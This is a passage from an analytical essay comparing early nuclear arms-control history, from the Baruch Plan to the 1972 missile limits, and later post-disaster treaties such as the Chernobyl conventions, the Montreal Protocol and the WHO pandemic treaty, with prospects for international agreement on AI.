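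Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required much larger changes. They suggest a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, leaders much more worried about a long arms race, equality in both nuclear and conventional forces, or a coerced end to the Soviet programme. They think equality would have made a symmetrical deal easier to find, which conflicts with the view that a monopoly is the best time to bargain. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. Roosevelt's survival is a less promising alternative, since Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think Truman began more open to cooperation than Roosevelt was at the end.

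### What one case can show

The nuclear case can refute sweeping claims, such as that no government with a decisive weapon would ever discuss handing it over, but a single case cannot give the odds that a future monopolist will reach an agreement. It also shows mistakes that officials can make. Groves's forecast is the most instructive of these, because he had the best access to secrets, used it to win the argument, and was wrong by 16 years.

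The Soviet side is less certain. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they had relatively little historical work on the Soviet Union to draw on. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Russian archives have since released extensive material on the early nuclear programme, up to the mid-1950s. That material helps more with what the scientists built and when than with what Stalin would have accepted, since he seldom explained himself and nobody made him a better offer.

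### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI, and most of them make agreement on AI look harder. Governments owned and paid for atomic energy in its first decades, whereas companies develop most AI and will probably keep doing so whatever governments do. Truman could have ordered Oak Ridge to shut, but a president who wanted to pause a private laboratory would face shareholders, customers and courts. Agreement on AI is easier in one respect, because a government can regulate a company without disarming itself. In 1946 the American armed forces were being asked to give up their own weapon.

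AI already matters to the economy, whereas atomic energy had hardly any commercial use in the 1940s. A strict limit on AI would therefore cost more and affect far more people. Entering the field is also cheaper, so a treaty would need more parties and others would catch up sooner.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because outsiders can detect nuclear tests and control the nuclear supply chain without disrupting much industry. MIRI's argument that chipmaking is concentrated suggests that the difference is smaller. Groves's experience with uranium is a reason for caution, since he too believed that his side controlled nearly all of a scarce input. But chips are harder to replace than ore, because a state can find uranium by sending out geologists, while it has to learn to manufacture advanced chips. Control of the chip supply could therefore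 last longer than control of uranium did in the 1940s.

Everyone could see the danger of atomic bombs after August 1945. The accident risks of AI are more subtle and can sound far-fetched, so fear may do less to bring governments to negotiate. But Hiroshima also showed how powerful the weapon was, and Stalin responded by racing to build his own. An AI accident that mainly hurt the country responsible would instead show that the technology was dangerous to its owner, which might be a better basis for agreement than proof that it could destroy an enemy.

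Some differences favour agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and that their interests are less directly opposed. They wrote that in 2021, and it looks optimistic given current American arguments for holding China back. They also describe AI research as more open than the Manhattan Project, which should make it harder for one official to monopolise the evidence as Groves did, though it also helps the technology spread. Conditions in 1945 were more favourable in one respect, because the public had just lived through a catastrophic war and was ready for radical schemes.

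Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more add little, so it can accept a limit. AI has no obvious point beyond which further advances add little, and a state that stopped early might fear falling further behind each year. This difference is a reason to doubt that later nuclear treaties, which rivals signed when they already had large arsenals, can serve as models for AI. It does not explain the failure of 1946, because no country was then close to having enough weapons to retaliate after any attack.

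## Nuclear agreements made after the American monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Washington and Moscow still accepted several kinds of limit between 1956 and 1972, by which time five countries had the bomb. These limits show that nuclear agreement did not require a monopoly, but none of them reduced a nuclear stockpile, so people who think the real chance passed in the 1940s can cite the same record. The clearest case of a window that closed for good is the chance to ban hydrogen bomb tests before anyone had the weapon, a treaty that nobody proposed to Moscow.

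### The hydrogen bomb before it existed

A hydrogen bomb uses the heat and pressure of an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, whose atoms fuse and release far more energy. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding it, so the weapon has no natural maximum size. In the autumn of 1949 nobody knew how to build one, or whether it was possible. Members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, raised the question with President Truman in a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, and told him that such a bomb would obliterate 100 or more square miles.

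The Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme, although their report gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the weapon, hoping to set an example. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the president to invite every nation to join a pledge not to develop it. Fermi later testified at a hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

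Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not see why Stalin would follow an American example. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to think Stalin would. The Fermi-Rabi pledge did not depend on Stalin following an example, because the United States would be bound only if others accepted, and it could find out if they cheated.

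### Why a test was easier to see than a bomb

Bundy developed the pledge into a treaty that the two governments could have signed. Each would have agreed not to set off a thermonuclear explosion large enough for its traces to reach the international atmosphere, and no foreign official would have had to enter the Soviet Union.

The plan relied on two technical facts. The General Advisory Committee had found that only a full test would show whether a design worked, and that a country might need many tests. A government could therefore do calculations in secret, but it could not secretly acquire a hydrogen bomb it trusted. Winds also carry radioactive debris from large explosions, and American aircraft had collected such debris from the Soviet test only weeks earlier.

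A ban on bombs would have been hard to monitor from outside. A finished bomb fits in a warehouse, and outsiders could check the plants that make its fuel only from inside, as the American planners of 1946 had concluded. With a test ban, detectors outside Soviet borders would have revealed whether Moscow was keeping its promise and very little else. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, states accept this kind of monitoring most easily.

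The United States could also have withstood Soviet cheating. Fermi and Rabi thought its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion, it would still have had time to catch up. Bundy accepts the technical argument, but adds that any president who held back alone would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then seemed to break through.

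Still, the proposal had gaps. It offered a way to detect a test but not the preparations for one, so a government could have finished its theoretical work, left the treaty and tested at once. Both sides could have kept making atomic bombs. Negotiators would have had to define a thermonuclear test, which was awkward because the same committee strongly favoured "boosters", atomic bombs that use a little fusion fuel to increase their power.

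### Why nobody asked Moscow

Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options his advisers gave him, racing or abstaining alone, but nobody had presented a mutual ban as a third.

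Secrecy was one cause. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, did not know how many bombs the United States had. Fermi, Rabi and their colleagues obeyed the rules and did not lobby, and there is no record that anyone asked the two physicists to elaborate. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb were more active. Senator Brien McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief in its favour while the staff of his committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950), were studying the bomb in relation to international control.

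The failure of the Baruch Plan was a further obstacle to a more modest agreement. Acheson, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal had seen Moscow reject the plan, and by 1949 any softening on inspection looked dangerous in Washington. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that a less binding plan would cause too much dissent inside the government to be ready in time. A review of Bundy's later book, also in The New York Review of Books, says that officials never seriously considered another modest deal, which would have let the Soviet Union make bombs but limited the numbers on both sides.

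The Soviet test was a kind of warning shot for Americans. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, a history of arms control, describes the strong wave of fear that followed in the United States. That fear led to a larger weapons programme.

Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have agreed. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued their own program. But he was describing a halt by the United States alone. A ban that took effect only if both sides accepted it, and that American aircraft could monitor, would have given Stalin less to exploit.

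### The last attempt, in 1952

The early designs for the weapon Truman had ordered did not work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in March 1951, and the United States scheduled a full test for 1 November 1952. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Its members were Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency, and two former State Department officials, John Dickey and Joseph Johnson.

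On 6 May, Bush proposed that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). Because this needed no inspection, it would also show whether Moscow kept its word. Dulles suggested a different trial, in which each country would open one factory to neutral inspectors.

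At the same meeting, Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as chief planner, explained why a general standstill in armaments was nearly impossible. Negotiators would have to agree on categories of weapons and on how to treat replacements and training. A promise not to set off one kind of explosion avoided nearly all of these questions.

The panel argued that a successful American test would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was feasible and force their leaders to match it. The West also had more cities and other targets suited to such a large bomb than the Soviet Union did. Bush added that it was improper to test the bomb days before a presidential election, because the next administration would inherit a more dangerous world that it had no part in creating.

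Nitze replied with two serious objections, that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it, and that detection from a distance might not always work. He also hoped that an American hydrogen bomb would frighten Moscow into disarming. James Byrnes had gone to the London conference of 1945 with much the same hope and was disappointed.

In September the panel was still unsure whether to write a report. Its members feared a leak, according to a note of 5 September in the Truman Library (1952). A few days later, the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) described the American position towards the Soviet Union as "unusually favorable" and ruled out any major new approach until the end of the year, by which time the test would be over. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, dismissed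 the idea, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal.

The explosion on 1 November released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT and destroyed the island it stood on. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a fully thermonuclear one in November 1955. Bundy says of Fermi and Rabi's idea for a test ban that "it was then or never", because a ban could prevent the hydrogen bomb only before someone had tested one.

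That window lasted about three years, from the pledge in October 1949 to the test. One country's success was enough to close it, without diffusion to others. Entrenchment was part of the cause. Soon after Truman's announcement, the physicist Hans Bethe warned publicly that the atomic bomb could hardly be eliminated any longer because most American strategic plans relied on it. He did not want the same to happen with the hydrogen bomb.

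### What governments agreed instead

| Agreement | States with nuclear weapons | Time since first proposal | What it bound | How parties checked | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International Atomic Energy Agency**, statute signed October 1956, in force July 1957 | 3 | 2 years 10 months (Eisenhower, December 1953) | Civil projects that the agency assisted | Agency inspectors | The People's Republic of China, which was not admitted |
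| **Test moratorium**, November 1958 to August 1961, never signed | 3, then 4 | 4 years 7 months (India, April 1954) | All American, British and Soviet tests | Each state's own detectors | France |
| **Hotline**, June 1963 | 4 | 14 months (United States, April 1962) | Only the upkeep of a direct line | Regular use | All but the two superpowers |
| **Partial Test Ban Treaty**, August 1963 | 4 | 9 years 4 months (India, April 1954) | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Each state's own detectors | France and China |
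| **Non-Proliferation Treaty**, July 1968 | 5 | 9 years 9 months (Ireland, October 1958) | Transfer of weapons by those that had them, acquisition by the rest | Agency inspectors in states without weapons | France and China until 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan |
| **Missile and missile-defence limits**, May 1972 | 5 | 8 years 4 months (United States, January 1964) | American and Soviet missile launchers and interceptors | Satellites and other distant sensors | Britain, France and China |

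### The atomic energy agency

Of the larger agreements, the one reached fastest required the least of countries with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. Governments would give uranium to a new agency, which would help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and research. The Soviet Union objected that reactors would spread the means of making bombs, and at first demanded a ban on nuclear weapons before anything else. The United States went ahead with its allies, and the Soviet Union joined the talks in 1955.

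The agency's inspectors could go anywhere in a project it had assisted, to check that nobody diverted the material to military use. Governments kept their own mines and plants. This was a weaker version of the inspection scheme Barnard and colleagues had rejected in 1946, and it was all governments would accept. It did not cover the nuclear powers' weapons programmes.

### The moratorium and its collapse

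In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini was far more powerful than its designers expected. Radioactive dust fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on testing. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes how fear of fallout fed protest movements around the world. It cites a 2001 study estimating that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

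Eisenhower took a personal interest in ending tests, but his advisers were divided. In February 1955 he told reporters that he saw nothing to gain from a test ban separate from general disarmament. The United States changed its position in 1958, after scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could detect all but small explosions. The three nuclear powers stopped testing that November while their diplomats negotiated a treaty.

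No state had signed the testing moratorium, so each could leave when it liked. France had made no promise and tested its first bomb in February 1960. American officials worried that the Soviet Union was cheating underground, and in 1961 the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* put the intelligence on that question in a separate supplement. Moscow then broke the moratorium openly. It announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, began on 1 September, and set off more than 50 bombs within months, according to Time's *The Grimmest Meeting*. It had plainly been preparing during the talks.

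This supports Nitze's 1952 objection. A test ban without other limits does let a government prepare in secret and then leave. But diplomacy continued after the collapse. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records that on 21 November 1961, less than three months after its first new test, the Soviet Union agreed to return to the test-ban conference.

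### After the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for almost a week the two countries were close to war. Khrushchev then withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. During the crisis, their letters had taken hours to send, translate and decode. The following June the two governments signed the hotline agreement, which set up a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. The United States had suggested such a link six months before the crisis, so the crisis added urgency to an existing proposal.

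The test ban followed in August 1963, and it is the strongest evidence from any nuclear agreement that windows exist. Eisenhower had offered a ban confined to the atmosphere in April 1959. The United States and Britain offered one covering the atmosphere, space and the sea in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. Moscow refused both. In July 1963 it accepted almost the same terms as the 1962 offer, and the negotiators finished in under two weeks.

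Fear was probably not the only reason. Both countries had just completed large series of tests and had less need for new ones. The Soviet quarrel with China had become public, which gave Khrushchev a reason to improve relations with the West. Talks on a complete ban had stalled over underground tests, because a small buried explosion can look like an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would allow only three.

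The partial ban left out the tests that were hard to detect. In 1961 James Fisk, who led a panel of scientists on the subject, told Kennedy's disarmament adviser what the United States could detect without inspectors. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, he estimated a 60 to 90% chance of detecting an underwater explosion near the Soviet Union or China as small as 0.2 to 0.4 kilotons, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. He expected good coverage of 5-kiloton explosions high in the atmosphere if research went as planned over the next three years.

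The opening for agreement in 1963 was brief. Soviet statements on disarmament hardened between March and May, softened from June to October, and hardened again until the next April. The hotline agreement and the Partial Test Ban Treaty were both signed in the softer months, which began more than half a year after the Cuban missile crisis. *The Diplomacy of Disarmament*, a survey from the Carnegie Endowment, says of the atomic age that "fear has driven men to negotiate and fear has averted agreement", and 1963 is a good example of fear driving negotiation. The treaty also restricted its signatories less than it seemed to. Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after it than before, and nearly all the later tests were underground.

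### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China became the fifth country to have them in October 1964. Ireland had been urging the United Nations since 1958 to stop their spread. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on that aim, but the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty while the United States was considering a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. The United States dropped that plan, and in August 1967 the two governments put forward identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty.

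Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other states that joined agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their civil nuclear work. In return, they could expect help with peaceful uses. India objected to this inequality, refused to sign, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Global Times now makes the same complaint about American proposals on AI.

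Nine states have nuclear weapons now, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many governments did not want a bomb or relied on an ally's. But it was clearly still possible to slow the spread of nuclear weapons after five countries had them. The countries that had the weapons shared an interest in stopping others from getting them, and that interest grew each time another country did.

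### The limits of 1972

President Johnson proposed a freeze on missiles in January 1964. The Soviet Union, which was far behind and would have stayed behind under a freeze, declined. By the time talks opened in November 1969, it had roughly as many land-based missiles as the United States, and both countries could count each other's silos by satellite.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let each country defend two sites with 100 interceptors each. It was meant to keep both sides vulnerable, because a country that expected its rival to shoot down its missiles would build more of them. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet land-based launchers, with a separate ceiling for submarines. Each side promised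 not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, or to hide weapons from them.

*Cold War to Code War* (2024), an essay by the campaign group ControlAI, credits these verification methods with building trust and helping to slow the arms race. That is fair for missile defences, but the freeze did not cover warheads. In 1968 the United States first tested missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, and it began deploying them in 1970, while the talks were under way.

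A ban on missiles with multiple warheads would have had to come before they were successfully tested, because satellites can count silos but cannot see how many warheads each missile carries. Negotiators discussed a ban in 1970 but failed to agree. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973, and the opportunity was lost, as it had been with the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier. Henry Kissinger, who directed the American side, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

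### What the delay cost

Washington has declassified its own totals, and the Soviet figures are estimates by outside researchers.

| End of year | Event that year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 170 | 1 |
| 1952 | First hydrogen explosion | 840 | 50 |
| 1957 | Atomic energy agency opens | 5,500 | 660 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 28,100 | 4,200 |
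| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 29,600 | 9,400 |
| 1972 | Missile limits | 26,500 | 14,500 |

A cap on numbers in 1952 would have limited the two countries to fewer than a thousand warheads in total. By 1972 they had about 41,000 together, many of them hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet total alone went on to reach about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The United States would have gained most from an early cap because it then had about seventeen warheads for every Soviet one, but that lead would also have given the Soviet Union the least reason to accept.

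### Whether the chance was lost in the 1940s

One explanation of this record is that the superpowers could agree only once each was vulnerable to the other and could monitor it from a distance. The missile limits fit this well, since they came only after satellites and rough parity. The test ban fits only in part. The United States could already detect a Soviet test in 1949, so the long delay must have had other causes, and in 1963 it still had almost seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Moscow needed enough weapons to feel safe, which was well short of parity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty hardly fits, because it relied on the superpowers' shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries.

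The other explanation is that comprehensive control stopped being possible in the 1940s, leaving only partial measures. No later agreement came near the international ownership that Barnard and colleagues had proposed, and none could have. In 1946 an agency could have accounted for nearly all the bomb material in the world, but once governments had made it by the tonne, no inspector could be sure of finding it all. The Soviet government admitted in a disarmament proposal of May 1955 that states could evade controls and make bombs in secret. When the US Department of Energy published accounts of its own plutonium in 1996, it could not trace 2.8 tonnes, enough for several hundred bombs.

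The window for a comprehensive plan to control nuclear weapons closed for good, though Stalin would probably have refused such a plan while it was still practical. Partial measures, including treaties and voluntary cuts, have reduced the world's warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

The two explanations are easier to reconcile if agreements are separated by purpose. An agreement to keep a weapon from existing had to be reached before the first successful test. Agreements on how many weapons states may have, where they may test them and who else may get them could fail and be attempted again, though the danger was greater each time.

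A cap on AI training like the one in MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent a capability from being developed, so its supporters have good reason to speak of a deadline. Their problem is harder than the one Fermi and Rabi faced with the hydrogen bomb. A training run leaves no airborne debris for a rival's aircraft to collect. Fermi and Rabi could also let theoretical work continue, because a hydrogen bomb still needed a large test explosion to prove it, whereas progress in algorithms would itself undermine a cap on training. The opportunity to agree on a hotline, or on rules against passing dangerous models to terrorists, would not expire in the same way.

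## Which disasters and scares produced treaties, and how fast

*When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?* (2025), from The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, covers nuclear accidents, the hole in the ozone layer and three epidemics. Some of these scares led to binding treaties within months or a few years, and others led to none. People who expect a warning shot to produce an AI treaty usually cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, but one crisis is thin evidence, and the test ban that followed it had other causes too.

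### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and winds carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at the Swedish nuclear power station Forsmark detected abnormal radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and later resettled another 210,000.

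Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires a government to warn other countries of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries ask for and give emergency help. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the first took effect on 27 October 1986 and now has 136 parties. It could take effect so soon because it needed the consent of only three states.

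The drafting took less than four weeks. IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the agency's board called for the two agreements on 21 May. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August. Soviet specialists did not explain the Chernobyl accident to an international meeting until 25 August (IAEA 1986), so the negotiators settled what a government must do after an accident before they heard a full account of this one.

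The negotiators also had a text to work from. The Soviet Union had helped to write guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, which the IAEA published in 1984, and these became the basis of the early-warning convention, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The IAEA's published record of the negotiations includes these guidelines, the working drafts, and older guidelines on emergency assistance. The Soviet government had thus already accepted most of the content as voluntary advice, and Chernobyl made it willing to be legally bound.

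The early-warning convention requires a government to report when and where an accident happened and what it released, but no inspector checks the report. The convention covers reactors, fuel, waste and radioactive materials in civil use. For accidents it does not list, including those involving nuclear weapons, states "may" notify others but do not have to. The duty also applies only when a release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation of Chernobyl, said his government had been slow to speak because it did not grasp the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would spread abroad. A government that made the same misjudgement today could in good faith fail to notify other countries.

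Power stations remained under national rules. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a briefing report to the US Congress, describes expert groups recommending after Chernobyl that the IAEA review its safety standards, and says that half a dozen advanced countries did most of the standard-setting and regulation. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of the stations themselves until 1994. The AI counterpart of the 1986 conventions would be a duty to tell other governments that a dangerous model had escaped or been stolen, which would be useful but would fall far short of a cap on training compute.

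### Two accidents that produced no treaty

Seven years before Chernobyl, on 28 March 1979, a cooling failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted a reactor core. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. The accident did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry, which cancelled many planned reactors in the following years.

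After Three Mile Island, foreign governments collected American reports, sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but none of them pressed for a treaty. In both 1979 and 1986, the IAEA existed and no general treaty required countries to warn their neighbours, so neither explains why Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had such different results. The Option Space attributes the difference to the lack of harm abroad from Three Mile Island. That is the most likely reason, though Chernobyl was also a far worse accident, and other governments could put pressure on an embarrassed superpower.

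Three Mile Island did have a delayed effect. A scare that leads to no treaty can still give officials something to build on after the next one. In December 1979 the American industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows each company how it compares with the others. After Chernobyl, operators around the world followed this model when they set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators. From 1982 the IAEA also sent teams to review the safety of power stations, though only when a government asked.

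The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 is harder to explain this way. It had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was plain, and the IAEA had another 25 years of experience, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One reason may be that the treaties that were easy to agree on already existed. A new one would have had to set rules for how governments ran their power stations, which they had avoided in 1986.

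### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits the gases. Countries have since phased out 98% of these substances compared with 1990 levels.

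The Montreal Protocol followed soon after the discovery of the ozone hole, but it came 13 years after the first warning, and governments had done much of the work before the hole was found. The United Nations Environment Programme had been running talks, and governments had adopted a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery. DuPont, a leading manufacturer of CFCs, had developed alternatives that it could sell at a profit, so it switched from opposing limits on CFCs to supporting them. The Reagan administration usually disliked regulation but backed a strong treaty, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing.

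Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, so the hole served more as a warning than as proof. Governments did not need certainty to agree to the first version, because it only halved the use of the main CFCs. The parties tightened it as evidence and substitutes improved, and in 1990 they added a fund to help poorer countries comply.

The hardest part of the Montreal Protocol's history to repeat for AI is DuPont's switch to supporting limits on CFCs. An AI company with the best safety methods might gain from strict rules, much as DuPont gained from selling CFC substitutes. But DuPont's customers could switch to another refrigerant, while no company sells a harmless substitute for a more capable model.

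### Covid-19 and the missing annex

Covid-19 did not produce the fastest treaty, despite the scale of its harm and the World Health Organization's (WHO) practice with earlier outbreaks. After SARS, a respiratory disease that spread between countries in 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations within two years to require better reporting of outbreaks. The Option Space does not count this as a new treaty, but the regulations bind governments, so SARS could reasonably count as a success. The 2014 Ebola outbreak led only to calls for better coordination.

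WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, nearly two years after Covid-19 began to spread. They adopted one on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it gives nobody direct power to enforce it. The United States did not take part.

It has not taken effect either. Governments agreed on the text by leaving out an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", and the treaty cannot come into force without it. The annex would set out how countries share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and what share they get of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Governments planned to finish it by May 2026 and failed. The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) describes the dispute. African governments in particular want assured access to products developed from what they share,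 and South Africa's delegate told the assembly that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex". European governments with large drug industries say that compulsory sharing could discourage research.

By July 2026 the African countries and the European Union had each proposed a scheme with a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories and binding contracts. The two schemes differed over where samples and data would be kept and when a company would begin to owe something in return (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). At the September round, some delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). A ninth round ended on 13 November with progress but no finished annex, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more between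 January and March. Governments now aim to finish by May 2027.

After that, 60 countries have to ratify the treaty. Helen Clark, the former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, estimated in May 2026 that it could be two to three years from taking effect, and said the process gets harder the longer it drags on.

The veil of uncertainty does not help these negotiators, because each government can work out what it would give up under a rule. Governments with large drug industries know they will be asked to share vaccines, and African governments expect to be asked for samples. An AI treaty that promised to share the technology's benefits would face the same difficulty, because everyone already knows which countries have the leading companies.

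### Five conditions and the idea of a policy window

The Option Space draws five conditions from these cases. A shock is more likely to produce an international agreement when all of them are in place beforehand:

1. An institution can already bring governments together and draft a text. The IAEA had members on both sides of the Cold War, and it employed treaty lawyers as well as nuclear experts. Without it, The Option Space expects that governments would have needed years to do what they did in five months.
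2. It is clear what caused the harm. Radioactive traces led to a Soviet reactor, while the origin of Covid-19 became a quarrel between Washington and Beijing.
3. The harm crosses borders, so that several governments have a stake in preventing the next accident.
4. Governments' political interests point the same way. Soviet leaders had begun a policy of greater openness by 1986, and foreign pressure on them was intense.
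5. A workable response is ready, as the 1984 guidelines and the new refrigerants were.

The argument builds on the work of John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied how issues rise and fall on the agenda in Washington. In his account, three things have to coincide: people recognise a problem, experts have a proposal that looks feasible, and the political mood or the people in power favour action. Kingdon called the short period when this happens a "policy window", and the people who use it to push a prepared proposal "policy entrepreneurs". Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme and brokered the compromises in Montreal, was one. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 opened such a window and led to new AI safety institutes, but no binding treaty.

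Kingdon's windows are narrower than the windows for agreement that people claim for AI. They depend on attention and can open and close within months while the technology and the balance of power stay the same. Kingdon was also describing one government. A treaty needs his three conditions to coincide in several countries at once, and a scare that dominates the news in Washington may get little attention in Beijing.

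The five conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is weak. The Option Space draws them from four main cases, so a different list could fit those cases equally well. It chose well-documented cases that are often mentioned in writing on AI governance, which favours famous events over typical ones. It leaves others for later research, including acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. The study calls its result a rough map and warns against using it to make predictions.

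Political alignment is also difficult to judge except by the outcome. If the Reagan administration had blocked the Montreal Protocol, anyone applying the list would have said that the politics were not aligned. In a case outside the sample, the fallout from the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini had a clear source and harmed people from another country, but the partial test ban still took more than nine years because the nuclear powers did not want it sooner. In most of the sampled cases, the disaster or scare sped up governments that were already moving in the same direction, rather than creating the political will that people hope a warning shot would create.

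### Eight tests for an AI warning shot

In 2026, some writers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development drew up a stricter list of conditions for such an event. It must be vivid, sudden and surprising, and likely to happen early enough for governments to respond. People must blame AI for it, rightly or wrongly, and it must turn them against further development rather than persuade them to buy more AI. A credible policy must also be ready when it happens.

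Several of the events most discussed in AI governance do badly on these tests. A pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help would be vivid and sudden. But investigators still cannot agree on the origin of Covid-19, and proving that an AI system had helped make a pathogen would be harder still, especially if the culprit had spread the questions over several accounts and models. Governments would also want AI to design the vaccine, and the epidemic might distract officials while AI development continued at nearly the same speed.

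A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to notice. In 2021 hackers attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made much less impression abroad. Investigators could probably show that AI had been used in a future attack, but the obvious response would be to spend more on AI for defence. Military uses have a different problem. Drones and armed robots have spread gradually in Ukraine, and people have got used to each step.

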